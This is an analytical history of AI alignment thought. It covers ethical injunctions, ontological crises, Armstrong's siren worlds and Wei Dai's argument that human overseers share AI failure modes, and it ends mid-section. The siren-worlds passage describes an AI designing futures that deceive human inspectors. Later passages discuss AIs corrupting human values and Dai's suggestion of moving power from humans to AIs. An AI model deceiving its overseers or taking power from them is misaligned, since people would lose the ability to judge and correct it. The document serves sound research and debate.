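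One reader pointed out that corrupted humans would be the ones programming the AI. The contrast between humans and AI is weaker still for current models, which learn largely from human writing. According to a later comment that Issawiki quotes, an AI that faithfully imitates human friendliness could become unfriendly as it gains power, if people are friendly partly because they need others of similar power to cooperate with them.

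### An unfinished AI and a person who may be mistaken

Later in the same series, Yudkowsky used AI in nearly the opposite way. *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) begins with a self-modifying AI whose goal system is unfinished and may contain serious errors. Its programmers might want it to shut down automatically if it decides to do certain things. It should shut down without using the goal system to recalculate whether the act is right, because that system may be broken.

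Yudkowsky then applied this to people. An *ethical injunction* is a rule against doing something even when your own reasoning says it is right. LessWrong's index page *Ethical Injunctions* gives the example of robbing a bank to fund a good cause. Yudkowsky also argued that such rules protect against rare disasters. Someone may break a rule several times without harm and decide that doing so is safe, and then a single failure wipes out everything they gained.

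One LessWrong reader thought that injunctions were unnecessary and that a person should instead estimate the chance that their own reasoning has failed and include it in the calculation like any other probability. Another replied that anyone who could do that reliably would not need protection from themselves. The second reader seems right about the cases that matter most, where the faulty reasoning also affects the estimate. But an injunction covers only acts that someone thought to forbid in advance, so it gives little help in a situation nobody foresaw.

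In this essay, the person and the AI have the same problem, and the same kind of rule helps both. But Yudkowsky said his subject was human ethics and that he had brought in the AI to make a strange idea easier to see.

In December 2008 Yudkowsky considered what a benevolent AI might do to people with poor judgement. He was discussing *The Golden Age*, a novel by John C. Wright in which superintelligent machines allow adults to do anything peaceful, including editing their own minds. People can destroy their own judgement in one rash moment, and the law forbids anyone to cure them by force. Yudkowsky objected that the machines were offering people temptations they would never have met on their own. He had once thought that a benevolent superintelligence should go around offering people options and doing as they asked. Now he suggested that the more dangerous an act was, the more of it people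 should have to do without help. Someone who wanted to rewire their own brain, for example, might first have to learn the neuroscience. He was also ready to let a benevolent superintelligence decide which choices to withhold.

### Ontological crises

In this literature, an agent's *ontology* is the set of things in its picture of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an AI whose goal refers to those things. If the AI adopts a better picture, its old goal may no longer be well defined, and it cannot plan until it settles what the goal now means. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*.

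Dai illustrated the problem in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's picture of the world contains coins, furniture, people and pets, and its goal is in effect a formula that scores a list of such objects. A prankster replaces this picture with modern particle physics. The formula now receives particles where it expects coins, returns an error, and the robot crashes. A crash is one of the safer outcomes. The AI Alignment Forum's page on ontological crises describes a worse one, in which an AI revises its preferences to fit the new picture and becomes dangerous, perhaps without anyone noticing until something goes wrong.

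Dai thought people faced a similar crisis. In everyday thinking, the world consists of oneself, other people and "dumb matter". Pain is like a label attached to a person, and selfishness only requires treating the person labelled "self" differently from the rest. Physics has no such labels, but people who learn it do not crash like the robot, because they keep the everyday picture and use physics only for particular predictions. Dai found this rather clever, since it saves them from deciding which movements of particles count as pain. But he doubted it would still work if people could copy themselves or merge their minds.

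A commenter suggested a case that shows why. Suppose you believe that everyone's views should have equal weight, and ten people settle their disputes by voting. One of them then makes 90 copies of herself. She and her copies have 91 of the 100 votes if each copy counts as a person, but only one vote in ten if they all count as one person. The two rules gave the same result in every vote before the copying, so you can't tell from your past judgements which one you meant. You could make a new decision, but it would be hard to say that it followed from your old value.

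Another commenter thought the problem was smaller than Dai supposed. The mind already turns the physical world into a picture of people and objects, then judges that picture. Together, the two steps form a single process that goes from the physical world to a value judgement, so people's values do apply to the real world. This answers the worry about ordinary physics fairly well, because the process gives sensible results in the situations people actually meet. It helps less with the vote, where the first step no longer gives a clear number of people.

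People disagree about whether anyone has been through an ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai disagreed, because a believer who loses God still has a world of people and matter and most of the same values. When someone objected that this would be no comfort to a person who derived every duty from God's wishes, Dai replied that he doubted anyone's values really worked that way. *Ontological Crises*, a 2018 blog post, criticized the usual examples because it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis in them.

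Dai hoped that a single method for carrying values from one ontology to another might solve several ethical problems at once. He also took seriously the possibility that no principled method exists, which would justify some despair about morality.

### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was interested in a different weakness, the difficulty people have in judging a future that someone else has designed. His *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) begins with an evil AI that may only design possible future worlds and show them to people, who approve or reject each one. The AI must carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds.

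The AI would therefore design a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering. Armstrong described how he might fall for one. At first the world looks complicated and rather frightening, but something in it makes him want to look closer. It then seems to confirm his ideas about a good life, including some he had never put into words. He finds a satisfying answer to each doubt and feels he is growing wiser. The suffering is in parts of the world too complex for him to understand. The AI can design around his *inspection criteria*, meaning his values and every test or trick he might use to check the world, because they are far simpler than the world itself.

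Armstrong then removed the AI from the scenario. If a siren world is possible, anyone who searches through all possible futures for the one that people would rate highest may find it. Even if truly good worlds are more common than siren worlds, which also need machinery to hide what is wrong, the search would favour what he called *marketing worlds*. These are optimised to impress the inspector and may be bad in every other way. In a really good world, people don't spend their time proving to an outsider that they are happy. Human-like puppets could do that all day, so a world full of them would probably score higher. Extra checks do not solve this, because the search then favours worlds that pass those as well.

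Armstrong's remedy was a less thorough search. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one possible world in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is a marketing world. Searching all of them for the highest score would almost certainly produce a marketing world, while stopping at the first acceptable one would produce a marketing world only about one time in a million. He also suggested limiting the search to the roughly 33 million futures that could result from 25 important yes-or-no decisions, as long as none of those decisions involves switching on an AI that itself tries to impress the inspector.

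A reader objected that accepting a lower score does not by itself make a world better in the ways the inspector cannot see. That is true, although this kind of search does avoid deliberate deception. Another reader asked how anyone could search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that people might one day ask an AI to simulate the results of a decision, then approve the decision after a quick look. They would be in much the same position as Yudkowsky's Last Judge, with the added problem that the outcome may have been designed to win their approval.

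A siren world is very close to an adversarial example, with human judgement in place of the neural network, though the post does not mention adversarial examples. Armstrong credited the idea to an earlier proposal of Christiano's. Armstrong's argument is a thought experiment that assumes designers or searches powerful enough to find such worlds could exist.

### Armstrong's three human problems

In *AI safety: three human problems and one AI issue* (2017), Armstrong proposed that most of the issues in AI safety are really problems about humans. He listed three of these and one issue about AI:

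| Armstrong's category | His further point | Research he placed there |
|---|---|---|
| "Humans don't know their own values" | They know them better in retrospect than in advance | Friendly AI; learning values from behaviour; corrigibility |
| "Humans are not (idealised) agents and don't have stable values" | Humanity as a whole is even less of an agent | Robustness to adversaries |
| "Humans have poor predictions of an AI's behaviour" | This category probably needs subdividing | Transparency; robustness to changes between testing and use |
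| "AIs could become extremely powerful" (the AI issue) | If AIs were weak, human failings would matter less | Low-impact AI; Oracles, which only answer questions |

Some research belonged in more than one category. Corrigibility, for example, also helps when people predict an AI's behaviour badly.

Armstrong said that humans are not agents, meaning that other people or machines can threaten, trick, seduce, exhaust or drug them into acting against their own interests. If people had clear and stable values, it would be easy to define a trick and forbid it. Since they do not, someone has to work out how far even a heroin injection counts as a legitimate way to change what a person wants. He thought this was the greatest weakness of methods that learn values from human behaviour.

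Armstrong's "human problems" and Dai's "human safety problems" sound alike but refer to different things. When a cleaning robot from a factory misbehaves in an office, Armstrong counts it as a human problem because people failed to predict what the robot would do. Dai is concerned with people's own judgement, which could fail even if they predicted the robot perfectly. Armstrong's category about agents and stable values is the closest to Dai's usage. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai also worried about damage to human values, but thought even an "aligned" AI could cause it by accident.

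### Parallels and contrasts

Dai's 2012 post makes the clearest claim that people and AIs share a failure. Dai starts from a known problem for artificial agents, finds the same problem in people and looks for a common solution. *Ethical Injunctions* also describes a shared problem, although Yudkowsky was using the AI mainly as an illustration. The superstimuli essay uses a phrase from machine learning and describes something very like distributional shift, but does not say that AI systems fail this way too.

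The other texts describe people as fallible without claiming that AIs fail in similar ways. Yudkowsky treats corruption by power as a fault that an AI need not have. In his siren worlds and his three human problems, Armstrong treats people as weak parts of a plan for controlling AI. The discussion of siren worlds included a suggestion that some AIs might be tricked in their own ways, but Armstrong's argument does not depend on it.

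In 2018 Dai asked why he seemed to be the first to publicise the parallel between human and machine failures. A commenter replied that people had often discussed related problems, including superstimuli and extrapolated volition, but had mostly not described them as machine learning safety problems in humans. Dai agreed, but said this did not answer his question. His 2012 post shows he had already taken one problem from AI and looked for it in people. There is no similar evidence that Yudkowsky's or Armstrong's essays led him to the general argument.

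By 2017 nobody in this group had proposed systematically checking people for each known failure of AI systems. Nor had anyone argued that an AI could accidentally corrupt its principal's values while doing what the principal wants. Yudkowsky came closest in his remarks on *The Golden Age*, but the danger he described was that people would give in to temptation, and he trusted a good enough AI not to tempt them.

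## Wei Dai's 2018 argument that humans have AI safety problems

In 2012 Dai had considered whether one problem of artificial agents, the ontological crisis, also occurs in people. During 2018 he extended the comparison to AI safety problems in general and used it to criticise plans that rely on humans to keep AI safe. The argument takes up only one paragraph of a December post. He worked towards it in an earlier post and a comment, and defended it mostly in replies to other researchers.

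### From June to December 2018

In *A general model of safety-oriented AI development*, posted in June, Dai began by explaining why he found Christiano's iterated amplification scheme very hard to criticise. Whenever someone pointed out a flaw in one of its techniques, another technique could take its place, and the safety property that the scheme had to preserve was just as easy to replace. Dai concluded that the scheme was one of a large family, which he meant to describe with a general model in which a team adds a new AI in each round.

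The first team (T₀) may consist only of humans. If T₀ is safe, and a safe team after n rounds (Tₙ) always produces a safe next team (Tₙ₊₁), then every later team is safe too. The objection that such properties tend to drift concerns the second condition. If each round had a 98% chance of preserving safety (an invented figure), the chance of preserving it through 20 rounds would be only about 67%.

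The commenter who raised drift also complained that, under this model, explaining a particular decision by the team would require saying something like "our team of researchers wouldn't do such a stupid thing", which invites wishful thinking. The commenter wanted at least some of an AI's decisions to have explanations that did not treat it like a person. This complaint comes close to doubting the first condition, that the original humans are safe.

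Dai doubted it openly in November, in a discussion with Shah about Christiano's definition of alignment. Shah expected that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help people understand their values and, until they did, avoid irreversible actions with large effects. One way to do this is to ask a person before acting. Dai replied that one should think of the human as "a really badly designed AI". Nobody understands its architecture, its code is tangled and full of security holes, and it does not know its own ultimate values. It is safe only in the sense that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

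Nobody would let a much more powerful system send arbitrary questions to software described this way and act on the answers. Dai thought a powerful AI would have to break each decision into smaller questions that the human could safely handle, and infer from the answers what the human would say about the whole decision. An AI that did this badly might infer the wrong thing or damage the human's judgement by asking the questions.

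He put a similar question to DeepMind's safety team in a comment on Vika's post. He wrote that an AI's user is known to be safe only in a narrow range of environments, and may become unsafe if an intelligent AI quickly changes the user's surroundings in pursuit of its rewards. He thought this could perhaps be called a form of reward hacking, but the team's discussion of reward hacking did not mention it.

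On 13 December Dai posted *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*. A health problem made typing hard for him, so he condensed three planned posts into one, which is why the statement is so short. The first idea opens with the claim that many AI safety problems "are likely to have counterparts in humans". Dai argued that researchers therefore shouldn't assume that humans are safe and then try to prove by induction that the AIs those humans train and add to their team are also safe. He had set out this form of argument himself six months earlier. The second idea was an AI that ultimately answers to idealised humans, and the third was that aligned AI might speed up some kinds of intellectual progress more than others.

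### The steps of the argument

Dai never numbered the steps of his argument, but his posts and comments from those weeks contain four:

1. Human minds resemble learned systems. They consist at least partly of modules like those in machine learning, and they arose with little foresight.
2. Systems of this kind behave sensibly only on inputs fairly close to the ones that shaped them.
3. Powerful AI will put people in situations far from those.
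4. An argument that AI development is safe therefore cannot take the safety of the humans for granted.

The fourth step implies that whether a person is safe depends on the situation as well as the person, which is a stronger claim than that people make mistakes. The induction therefore has to account for both. Suppose the first condition holds, and the original team is safe in the situations it faces at the start. After ten rounds, the team has powerful new AIs and faces new situations, some of which those AIs have created. Even if the humans have not changed, their safety in the original situations is weak evidence of how they will behave in the new ones.

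The conclusion is only that anyone who relies on people's judgement in new conditions should justify doing so. People might still judge well in those conditions, and a plan involving human supervisors might still work.

In a later reply under Vika's post, Dai imagined a user that is itself an AI and has learned only part of a utility function. The function gives reasonable answers for a narrow range of situations, and a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses elsewhere. A second AI tries to help this user by finding the situation that the function rates highest, and ends up far outside the range where its answers are reasonable. A simple definition would count the second AI as aligned with the user, because it is optimising the user's function. Dai thought many people would find that unacceptable. He concluded that it is hard even to define alignment with a single user without some account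 of how that user can be unsafe.

### What the analogy adds

Christiano accepted that some inputs make people behave badly by the standards of their own idealised selves, and did not think many researchers would deny it. He asked what the comparison with machine learning added beyond this. He had not emphasised the parallel because the details of the problem and its possible solutions seemed to him quite different from those for security flaws in machine learning.

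He may have been thinking of how an engineer who finds an adversarial example can add it to the training data, retrain the network and test it on a million more images. Nobody can do this to a person, and it would be wrong to try. But people, unlike image classifiers, can talk over a decision with friends or sleep on it.

Dai answered that the comparison had changed his estimate of what share of possible inputs is dangerous. He had thought that people probably have something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of inputs, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour. He thought this called for much greater distrust of human safety and made the problem look harder to solve or avoid.

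The two pictures lead to different precautions. If human failures are like rare bugs, a designer can list the known ones, such as addiction or flattery, and have the AI avoid them. A new situation is then probably fine unless it is on the list. If people are reliable only in a small range of situations, such a list is not enough, because any new situation is suspect until there is some reason to trust people's judgement in it.

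The analogy is therefore meaningful, but it cannot establish which picture is right. The fragility of some learned systems is a reason to check whether people are fragile too, but it doesn't show how wide the range of situations is in which human moral judgement is reliable. Image classifiers are a poor guide to that range because they lack most of the abilities that people use to notice and correct mistakes.

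A commenter raised a different objection, asking how values could have adversarial examples at all. A classifier that labels a cat as a truck is wrong because the picture shows a cat. But if an AI is supposed to follow a person's values, there seems to be no standard by which those values could be wrong. They might be inconsistent or change over time, but those are different problems.

Dai said he was not sure how to think about this formally. His intuition was that people's values make sense only in a small region of possibilities and are more or less random outside it, and that it would be odd to treat the random part as what someone really wants. The commenter compared this to a partial function, which has no output for some inputs, just as division has no answer when the divisor is zero. A person asked to judge a very strange future would probably give some answer anyway, and an AI that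 took it at face value would be acting on a more or less random judgment.

This reply removes the need for an outside standard of right values, but it needs a way to tell noise from a real but surprising preference. Many people find a strange moral view absurd when they first hear it, and some of them later adopt it.

### Whether careful reasoning is a safeguard

Shah disputed the second step. He thought the analogy was weaker than it looked because people can reason explicitly as well as react quickly, and can know what they know. He expected their quick value judgements to be "horribly wrong" anywhere outside present environments. He did not think this was obviously true of the judgements they reach by explicit reasoning, because people reasoning that way should be able to detect that something strange is going on.

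He also pointed out that machine learning systems fail on adversarial examples very close to their training data, sometimes so close that a person can hardly see the change, while human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one where it evolved. Humans evolved in small bands of hunter-gatherers but have learned to do physics and run hospitals.

Dai granted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to discuss things with. But he thought it could be wrong very often in the short or medium run, and that perhaps only the small fraction of people who are especially good at it would eventually succeed. He also counted persuasive but wrong arguments as adversarial examples for explicit reasoning. Shah replied that he agreed on balance, but still found the case less clear than the one for machines.

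Both arguments overlook that physics and medicine, their examples of success, have experiments and patients to show when a theory is wrong. Moral reasoning has no such test, or at least a much weaker one, so the success of explicit reasoning in science is only limited evidence that it will find the right values in a new situation. Dai's distinction between the short and the long run also matters, because if careful thought usually reaches the right answer after fifty years, people are in little danger so long as nothing irreversible happens before then.

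Dai thought that having two systems gives people some protection, because the systems can check each other and people feel confused when the two disagree. He listed several ways this check can fail. Both systems may be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want. One system may be so confident that it overrides the other. Even when people notice that they are confused about their values, it isn't clear what the safe decision would be. He thought the check often protects people from exploitation by other people, with Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible exceptions. But he did not expect it to hold against a much more powerful search for weaknesses.

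He asked Shah whether anyone had tried the same thing in machine learning, with different kinds of systems checking one another. Shah had not come across exactly that but knew of related work. Adversarial examples tend to transfer between neural networks with different designs, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. Some researchers had trained separate systems to detect altered images. Others had used methods that, roughly, classify an image by comparing it with similar known images. Shah believed these methods tended to be more robust, but he did not know whether anyone had tried combining them with neural networks.

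If the finding about combined networks carries over to people, the protection depends on how different the two checks are. A person's intuitions and arguments come from the same brain, and usually from the same upbringing and friends, so a second opinion from someone with a very different background may help more than thinking longer alone.

### Instinct and the creatures in the game

Dai had described moral and philosophical reflection as one of people's built-in safety mechanisms. One commenter on the December post felt the opposite, that reflection is the dangerous part because it can lead anywhere, while basic instincts hold people back. In the commenter's view, if your grand theory of society says that a class of people must die to bring about a golden age, and your gut says that killing so many people is wrong, you should listen to your gut.

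Dai replied that gut instincts come from a very narrow range of experience, and he asked the commenter to imagine a case far outside it. You are playing a game on a very powerful computer, some time in the future, and you discover that the game has accidentally evolved a species of artificial creatures that seem to be sentient. May you shut the game down? He then varied the case:

- You save the state of the game first, and may or may not plan ever to resume it.
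- You cannot save the game, but you could recreate the same creatures later from the random seed that produced them.
- The same creatures appear every time the game runs, and many other copies are running elsewhere in the galaxy, some of them for ever.
- Two copies with identical creatures are running on the same computer, and you want to shut down one of them.

He also asked what you owe the creatures in general, and whether you have to prevent their suffering or give them happier lives than they would otherwise have had.

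Most people probably react strongly to the first question and much less strongly by the third or fourth. Instincts about killing developed among creatures who die once and cannot be restored from a file. In Dai's view, refusing ever to switch the game off doesn't solve the problem either, because if shutting it down is acceptable, keeping it running may waste resources that could have done a great deal of good.

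Another commenter tried to answer the questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who holds that the serious wrong in such cases is irreversibly destroying something unique. On this view, you may not end the game, but you may save it and stop if there is some chance of resuming it. You may also delete identical copies if you need the resources.

Dai tested the principle on a smaller case, in which two creatures live in separate computers that are isolated from each other. One creature can press a button that destroys the other's computer and brings a small reward. It never had access to the other creature's knowledge, so it would lose nothing unique by pressing the button, and the principle seemed to allow it. Dai then supposed that the first creature could read the other's experiences, and that the other was suffering terribly with no end in sight. The principle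 now seemed to ignore the suffering and forbid pressing the button, because the suffering creature is a unique store of knowledge. Dai thought both answers were wrong. The commenter replied that the principle was meant for real-life cases and did not have to cover every imaginable one.

This exchange supports both sides of the larger dispute. A principle that sounds reasonable in familiar cases gave answers Dai found plainly wrong in a strange one, so reflection can lead people astray, as the first commenter feared. But Dai found the fault by reflecting further, with help from an intuition about suffering. He later suggested System 1 and System 2 should each act as a safety check on the other, which incorporates part of the first commenter's point.

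In the example of the golden age, instinct is reliable because mass killing is an old and familiar kind of wrong. It is much less reliable about the creatures in the game. Always trusting instinct over theory, or theory over instinct, would go wrong in one of the two cases, and a person in a new situation may not know which kind of case they are in.

### How far and how fast AI will move people

The third step is a prediction, and Shah answered that people can control the pace. In the November discussion, he proposed gradually expanding what AI does, which would give people time to work out what they want. They would answer an AI's questions cautiously and deliberate at length before approving anything that seemed likely to have large effects. In December he added that researchers who hope to improve safety in step with AI's abilities can leave this problem for later.

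Dai thought the second point made sense, but wanted researchers to at least acknowledge that the problem exists and that someone will have to solve it. He replied to the first point that coordination is really hard, because people would have to agree to go slowly and those who went faster might gain an advantage.

Gradual change helps only if people's judgement keeps up with it. Someone who learns to drive in a quiet town and then moves to larger cities can adjust at each stage because near misses and other drivers' horns alert them to their mistakes. If a series of small changes slowly alters what people value, they may get no such warning, because each stage will look acceptable from the one before. Shah's proposal therefore deals well with sudden shocks, but it needs a separate way to notice slow mistakes.

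Christiano replied to the fourth step by separating two groups of humans. In iterated amplification, some people help train the AI, and others are the users whom the finished AI serves. Designers can reduce failures in the first group by training these supervisors. Christiano thought most of the remaining faults could not be removed, so designers can also use the supervisors' answers in ways that tolerate those faults. The users are different because a highly trained supervisor cannot stand in for the person whose wishes the AI is trying to serve.

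An induction could therefore start from a much narrower assumption than "humans are safe", such as that trained people usually answer small, ordinary questions correctly in a controlled setting. Researchers can test this assumption. It would satisfy Dai's demand for an argument about the trainers, but his worry about the user would remain, and Christiano described addressing it as a separate task.

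### Obligation and opportunity

Dai draws two practical conclusions in the paragraph of 13 December. The first is that AI designers should consider whether a design makes human safety problems worse than another design would. The second is that AI might also reduce those problems, either by helping people with moral and philosophical reflection or by taking over power from "probably unsafe humans" and giving it to new AIs designed from the start to be safe.

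Shah's first summary of the post for his newsletter said that people might do bad things if they gained a lot of power or began to think much faster, and that researchers now had a chance to build AI that was more cautious and less biased. Dai pointed out that this covered the opportunity but left out the obligation. He argued that even an aligned AI could make human safety problems worse, and could lead to a worse future than if people had become more intelligent by some other means. Shah added this point to the summary.

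Meeting the obligation requires comparing designs, which can be done without knowing how to make people safe. Two AI models might be equally good at planning but present their plans differently. One gives its user a complete plan for reorganising a company and asks for a yes or no. The other explains the main choices one at a time, starting with those the user can easily reverse. Any reason to think that people judge the first kind of question badly counts against the first design, whether or not anyone can improve the user's judgement in general. Dai had also given a moral reason in November, which was that AI researchers and companies have some responsibility for problems they create.

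Shah doubted that an AI could address human safety problems, because it seemed very hard to build safe AI that did not rely on humans to determine what good behaviour is. He argued that people had tried for thousands of years to work out what is good, without much agreement, and that it would be very hard to build a system that did better and was completely correct. Dai answered that thousands of years of human thought is a tiny fraction of the computation that the universe could support. He had also chosen the word "address" over "solve" to avoid implying that a complete solution must exist. Dai was pessimistic for a different reason. He thought someone would probably build an AI that was unaligned, or aligned but unsafe, before anyone had worked these ideas out.

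Transferring power to AI raises a difficulty that using AI to assist reflection does not. People would have to judge, in conditions nobody had met before, that the new AIs were safer than themselves, and the rest of the argument gives them reason to distrust such judgements. A mistake in an AI that only helps people think is easier to correct, because people still have the power to correct it.

### Experiments on people

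Most of the dispute about the analogy took place without data. In a later comment, Dai asked for research that would develop the idea of human safety problems or give "some empirical evidence as to how much of a problem it really is". Experiments in psychology and machine learning bear on whether someone can use a machine to find inputs that mislead people, which is one part of the problem.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) looked for such inputs in images in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs from pairs of categories, such as cats and dogs or snakes and spiders, so that a group of ten neural networks would put each one in the wrong category. No pixel could change by more than 32 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. They also processed the images in a way that imitates the human eye, expecting this to help the effect carry over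 to people. Then they showed the images to 38 volunteers for roughly 65 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked which of the two categories they had seen.

The volunteers made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals. The alterations might simply have made the pictures harder to see, so the researchers also tested the same alterations turned upside down, which reduced accuracy much less. In another test, the photograph belonged to neither category, and people chose the alteration's intended category more often than chance would predict.

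The researchers used only neural networks to design the alterations, so the result shows that people and networks share some weaknesses in vision. This answers part of Christiano's question, because the resemblance goes beyond the fact that both make mistakes. But the result also fits Shah's view, because the effect appeared when people had only a glimpse and no time to think. A person who can look at a photograph for as long as they like will usually see what is in it.

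*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit. The researchers showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, for example a vase of flowers, and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither looked anything like a cat, and people typically felt they were guessing. Yet they chose the version altered towards "cat" reliably more often than the half expected by chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

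Having time to look at an image therefore does not completely remove the influence. But the experiment made people choose between two wrong answers and measured a bias in their guesses. Nobody mistook a vase for a cat, whereas a neural network given a similar image may name the wrong object with great confidence, which is a far more serious failure.

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) comes closer to Dai's worry because it used a trained machine to steer people's choices. The researchers recorded people doing a simple task and trained a neural network to predict what a person would choose next. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to influence the first network's choices, so it could practise as often as necessary without people. Finally, they tested the adversary on real participants.

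In the first of three tasks, participants chose between two boxes on each of 100 trials and sometimes received a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which boxes would contain a reward. Its goal was to get people to favour one box, the target, but it had to put exactly 25 rewards in each box over the session. Participants chose the target on about 70% of trials. The adversary tended to place the other box's rewards on trials where it predicted the person would choose the target, so the person never found out about them.

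Suppose you are a participant and have found rewards in the target box 18 times in 60 tries, and in the other box 4 times in 40 tries. (These figures are invented.) You would reasonably conclude that the target is better, at 30% against 10%. The adversary led you to this conclusion by controlling what you saw, without telling you anything false or exploiting any obvious fault in your reasoning. Careful thought would help only if it led you to suspect that the rewards depended on your habits, so this result raises a problem for Shah's safeguard that the image experiments do not.

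In the second task, people had to press a key for one symbol and not press it for another. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and people made nearly a quarter more mistakes than with a random order. In the third, people repeatedly invested money with the adversary, which decided how much to return. The researchers trained one version to earn as much as possible and another to make the earnings equal. Both did well, so the same ability to predict people could serve a selfish aim or a fair one.

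None of these experiments tests values in the sense that matters to Dai's argument. In the image studies, participants judged what a photograph showed, which is a matter of fact. Participants choosing between boxes wanted rewards throughout, and the adversary changed only their beliefs about how to get them. In the symbol task, people knew which response was correct but failed to make it in time. The experiments also used familiar objects or simple tasks in ordinary conditions, so they provide very little evidence about how judgement holds up in situations as strange as the creatures in the game.

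A test of values would need to show that people came to care about something different and that they would reject the change on careful reflection. Researchers could, for example, ask people for their considered views on a moral question and then have an AI search for arguments that change those views. Weeks later, they could explain how the AI had chosen its arguments and ask people which view they now endorsed. The result would still be inconclusive, because the arguments might have changed the standards people use when they reflect. There are also ethical limits on how far researchers should go in trying to damage volunteers' values.

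### Whether Dai was the first

Dai's second December post describes two ways AI might corrupt human values. In a comment under it, he asked why nobody seemed to have publicised the parallel before him, since it seemed obvious to him. He wondered whether researchers were too focused on narrow technical problems, too worried about public relations, or too optimistic to welcome evidence that safety might be harder than they thought. He also said that when he had raised the subject with people who worked on machine learning safety, most had not replied.

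The example he linked to was probably his question to DeepMind. Shah defended the silence by saying that the paper's main author, Leike, did not use the forum as far as he knew, and that busy people cannot reply to everything. Dai was unconvinced, since his comments might have been the only substantial public ones about the paper. Leike eventually answered that people who supervise an AI must at least realise when their judgement is unreliable and turn to some other process or ask for help.

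Shah gave the fullest explanation of why the parallel had received so little attention in print. He said that he had focused narrowly on technical work himself, though he was new to the field, and that papers on this subject felt harder to publish. He added that researchers tend to use their public writing for their own projects because writing takes so much time. He guessed that most researchers would privately agree that the problem was plausible enough to be worth thinking about. Christiano said that he had discussed the problem and sometimes worked on it, but that his experience was more useful for intent alignment.

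Several people had considered parts of the idea before Dai's December post. The commenter who told Dai that related discussions were common had seen people apply robustness and distributional shift to the humans in Christiano's scheme, and had also raised the subject in that context. Another researcher's theoretical work on reinforcement learning had allowed for "corrupt states", in which human judgement fails badly. Shah and his colleagues at Berkeley had discussed whether humans have adversarial examples, though usually in vision. Elsayed and colleagues had made their experiment public in February 2018, and in 2016 Amodei and colleagues had compared distributional shift with a person's first attempt at an unfamiliar task.

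Shah had recently applied the concept of distributional shift to human values in a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. Dai asked whether he had made that connection before reading Dai's posts. Shah answered that he had talked about it earlier but not written about it, and that he had begun applying the concept "to everything" around May of that year. He said the posts had made him more likely to bring it up in the interview.

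Others had noticed before Dai that particular machine failures have human counterparts. He has a much stronger claim to being the first to make the general argument that researchers should expect many known AI safety problems to have counterparts in people, and should stop treating human supervisors as a safe starting point. Nobody who replied to him pointed to an earlier public statement of this argument. The commenter who had seen the most related discussion thought the framing would be useful for examining how each known AI safety problem applies to people.

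## How AI might corrupt human values, by accident or by design

On 16 December 2018, three days after he argued that people have AI safety problems, Dai posted "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". He asked how to stop AIs that count as aligned from unintentionally corrupting human values, and how to defend people against AIs that do it on purpose. The post is short, and Dai explained much of his reasoning only in reply to commenters' objections.

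### Four routes to accidental corruption

Learned systems have trouble with adversarial examples and distributional shift, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. He described four ways an AI could cause such failures while trying to help.

An AI might give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development can't keep up. Suppose a couple believe that parents should do their best for their children, and an AI offers to let them choose their child's temperament in detail. Their belief doesn't tell them whether to choose contentment or ambition. People might work out a sensible view of such choices over a few decades, but the couple have to decide this year.

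An AI might also invent options that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, such as stronger versions of addictive games and social media. In Yudkowsky's essay on superstimuli, competing companies created the temptations, but a helpful AI might create one because somebody asked for a really good game. A player who hates being unable to stop has lost self-control but still has the same values. If the player stops minding, their values have changed, and the change is corruption if they would reject it on careful reflection. One commenter doubted that the problem was neglected, because they thought almost everyone spending their lives in addictive virtual reality was among the easiest catastrophes to imagine.

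The third route begins when an AI tries to find out what people most want or like. If it tests many possibilities and keeps whatever gets the best reaction, it is in effect searching for adversarial examples to their values. It may find something wonderful, or something people wrongly judge to be wonderful.

Finally, an AI might produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because the user asked for them. It could do this without saying anything false about the world, and it may find the arguments convincing itself. Forbidding AIs to discuss morality would prevent this, but it would also deprive people of good arguments.

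Dai acknowledged that new technologies and addictions would cause some of this harm without AI. He expected AI to make it much worse by speeding up the invention of such things more than progress in handling them safely. An AI that helped equally with both would therefore be less of a threat.

### A search that finds errors in someone's values

Dai gave no numbers in his example of a user whose values give sensible answers only in a familiar region, but some invented ones show why a search makes the problem worse. Suppose the user's values give every possible outcome a score. The scores of familiar outcomes are accurate, and the highest is 10. Another 1,000 outcomes are unfamiliar, and each is really worth 0. The user misjudges each of these by an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.

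Most of these errors are small, but about 23 in 1,000 unfamiliar outcomes still score above 10. The highest score among 1,000 such outcomes is on average about 16, or 3.24 standard deviations above zero. An AI that picks the highest-scoring outcome therefore passes over one worth 10 for one worth 0.

| Unfamiliar outcomes the AI considers | Average top score among them | Chance that the top score beats the best familiar outcome | True value of the top scorer |
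|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 21% | 0 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 90% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | Almost 100% | 0 |

The user is equally unreliable in every row, and only the size of the search changes. Someone with a weak AI might never encounter the worst errors in their own values, while a more capable AI would find them quickly. The user would confirm the score of 16 if asked, so the AI doesn't have to deceive them.

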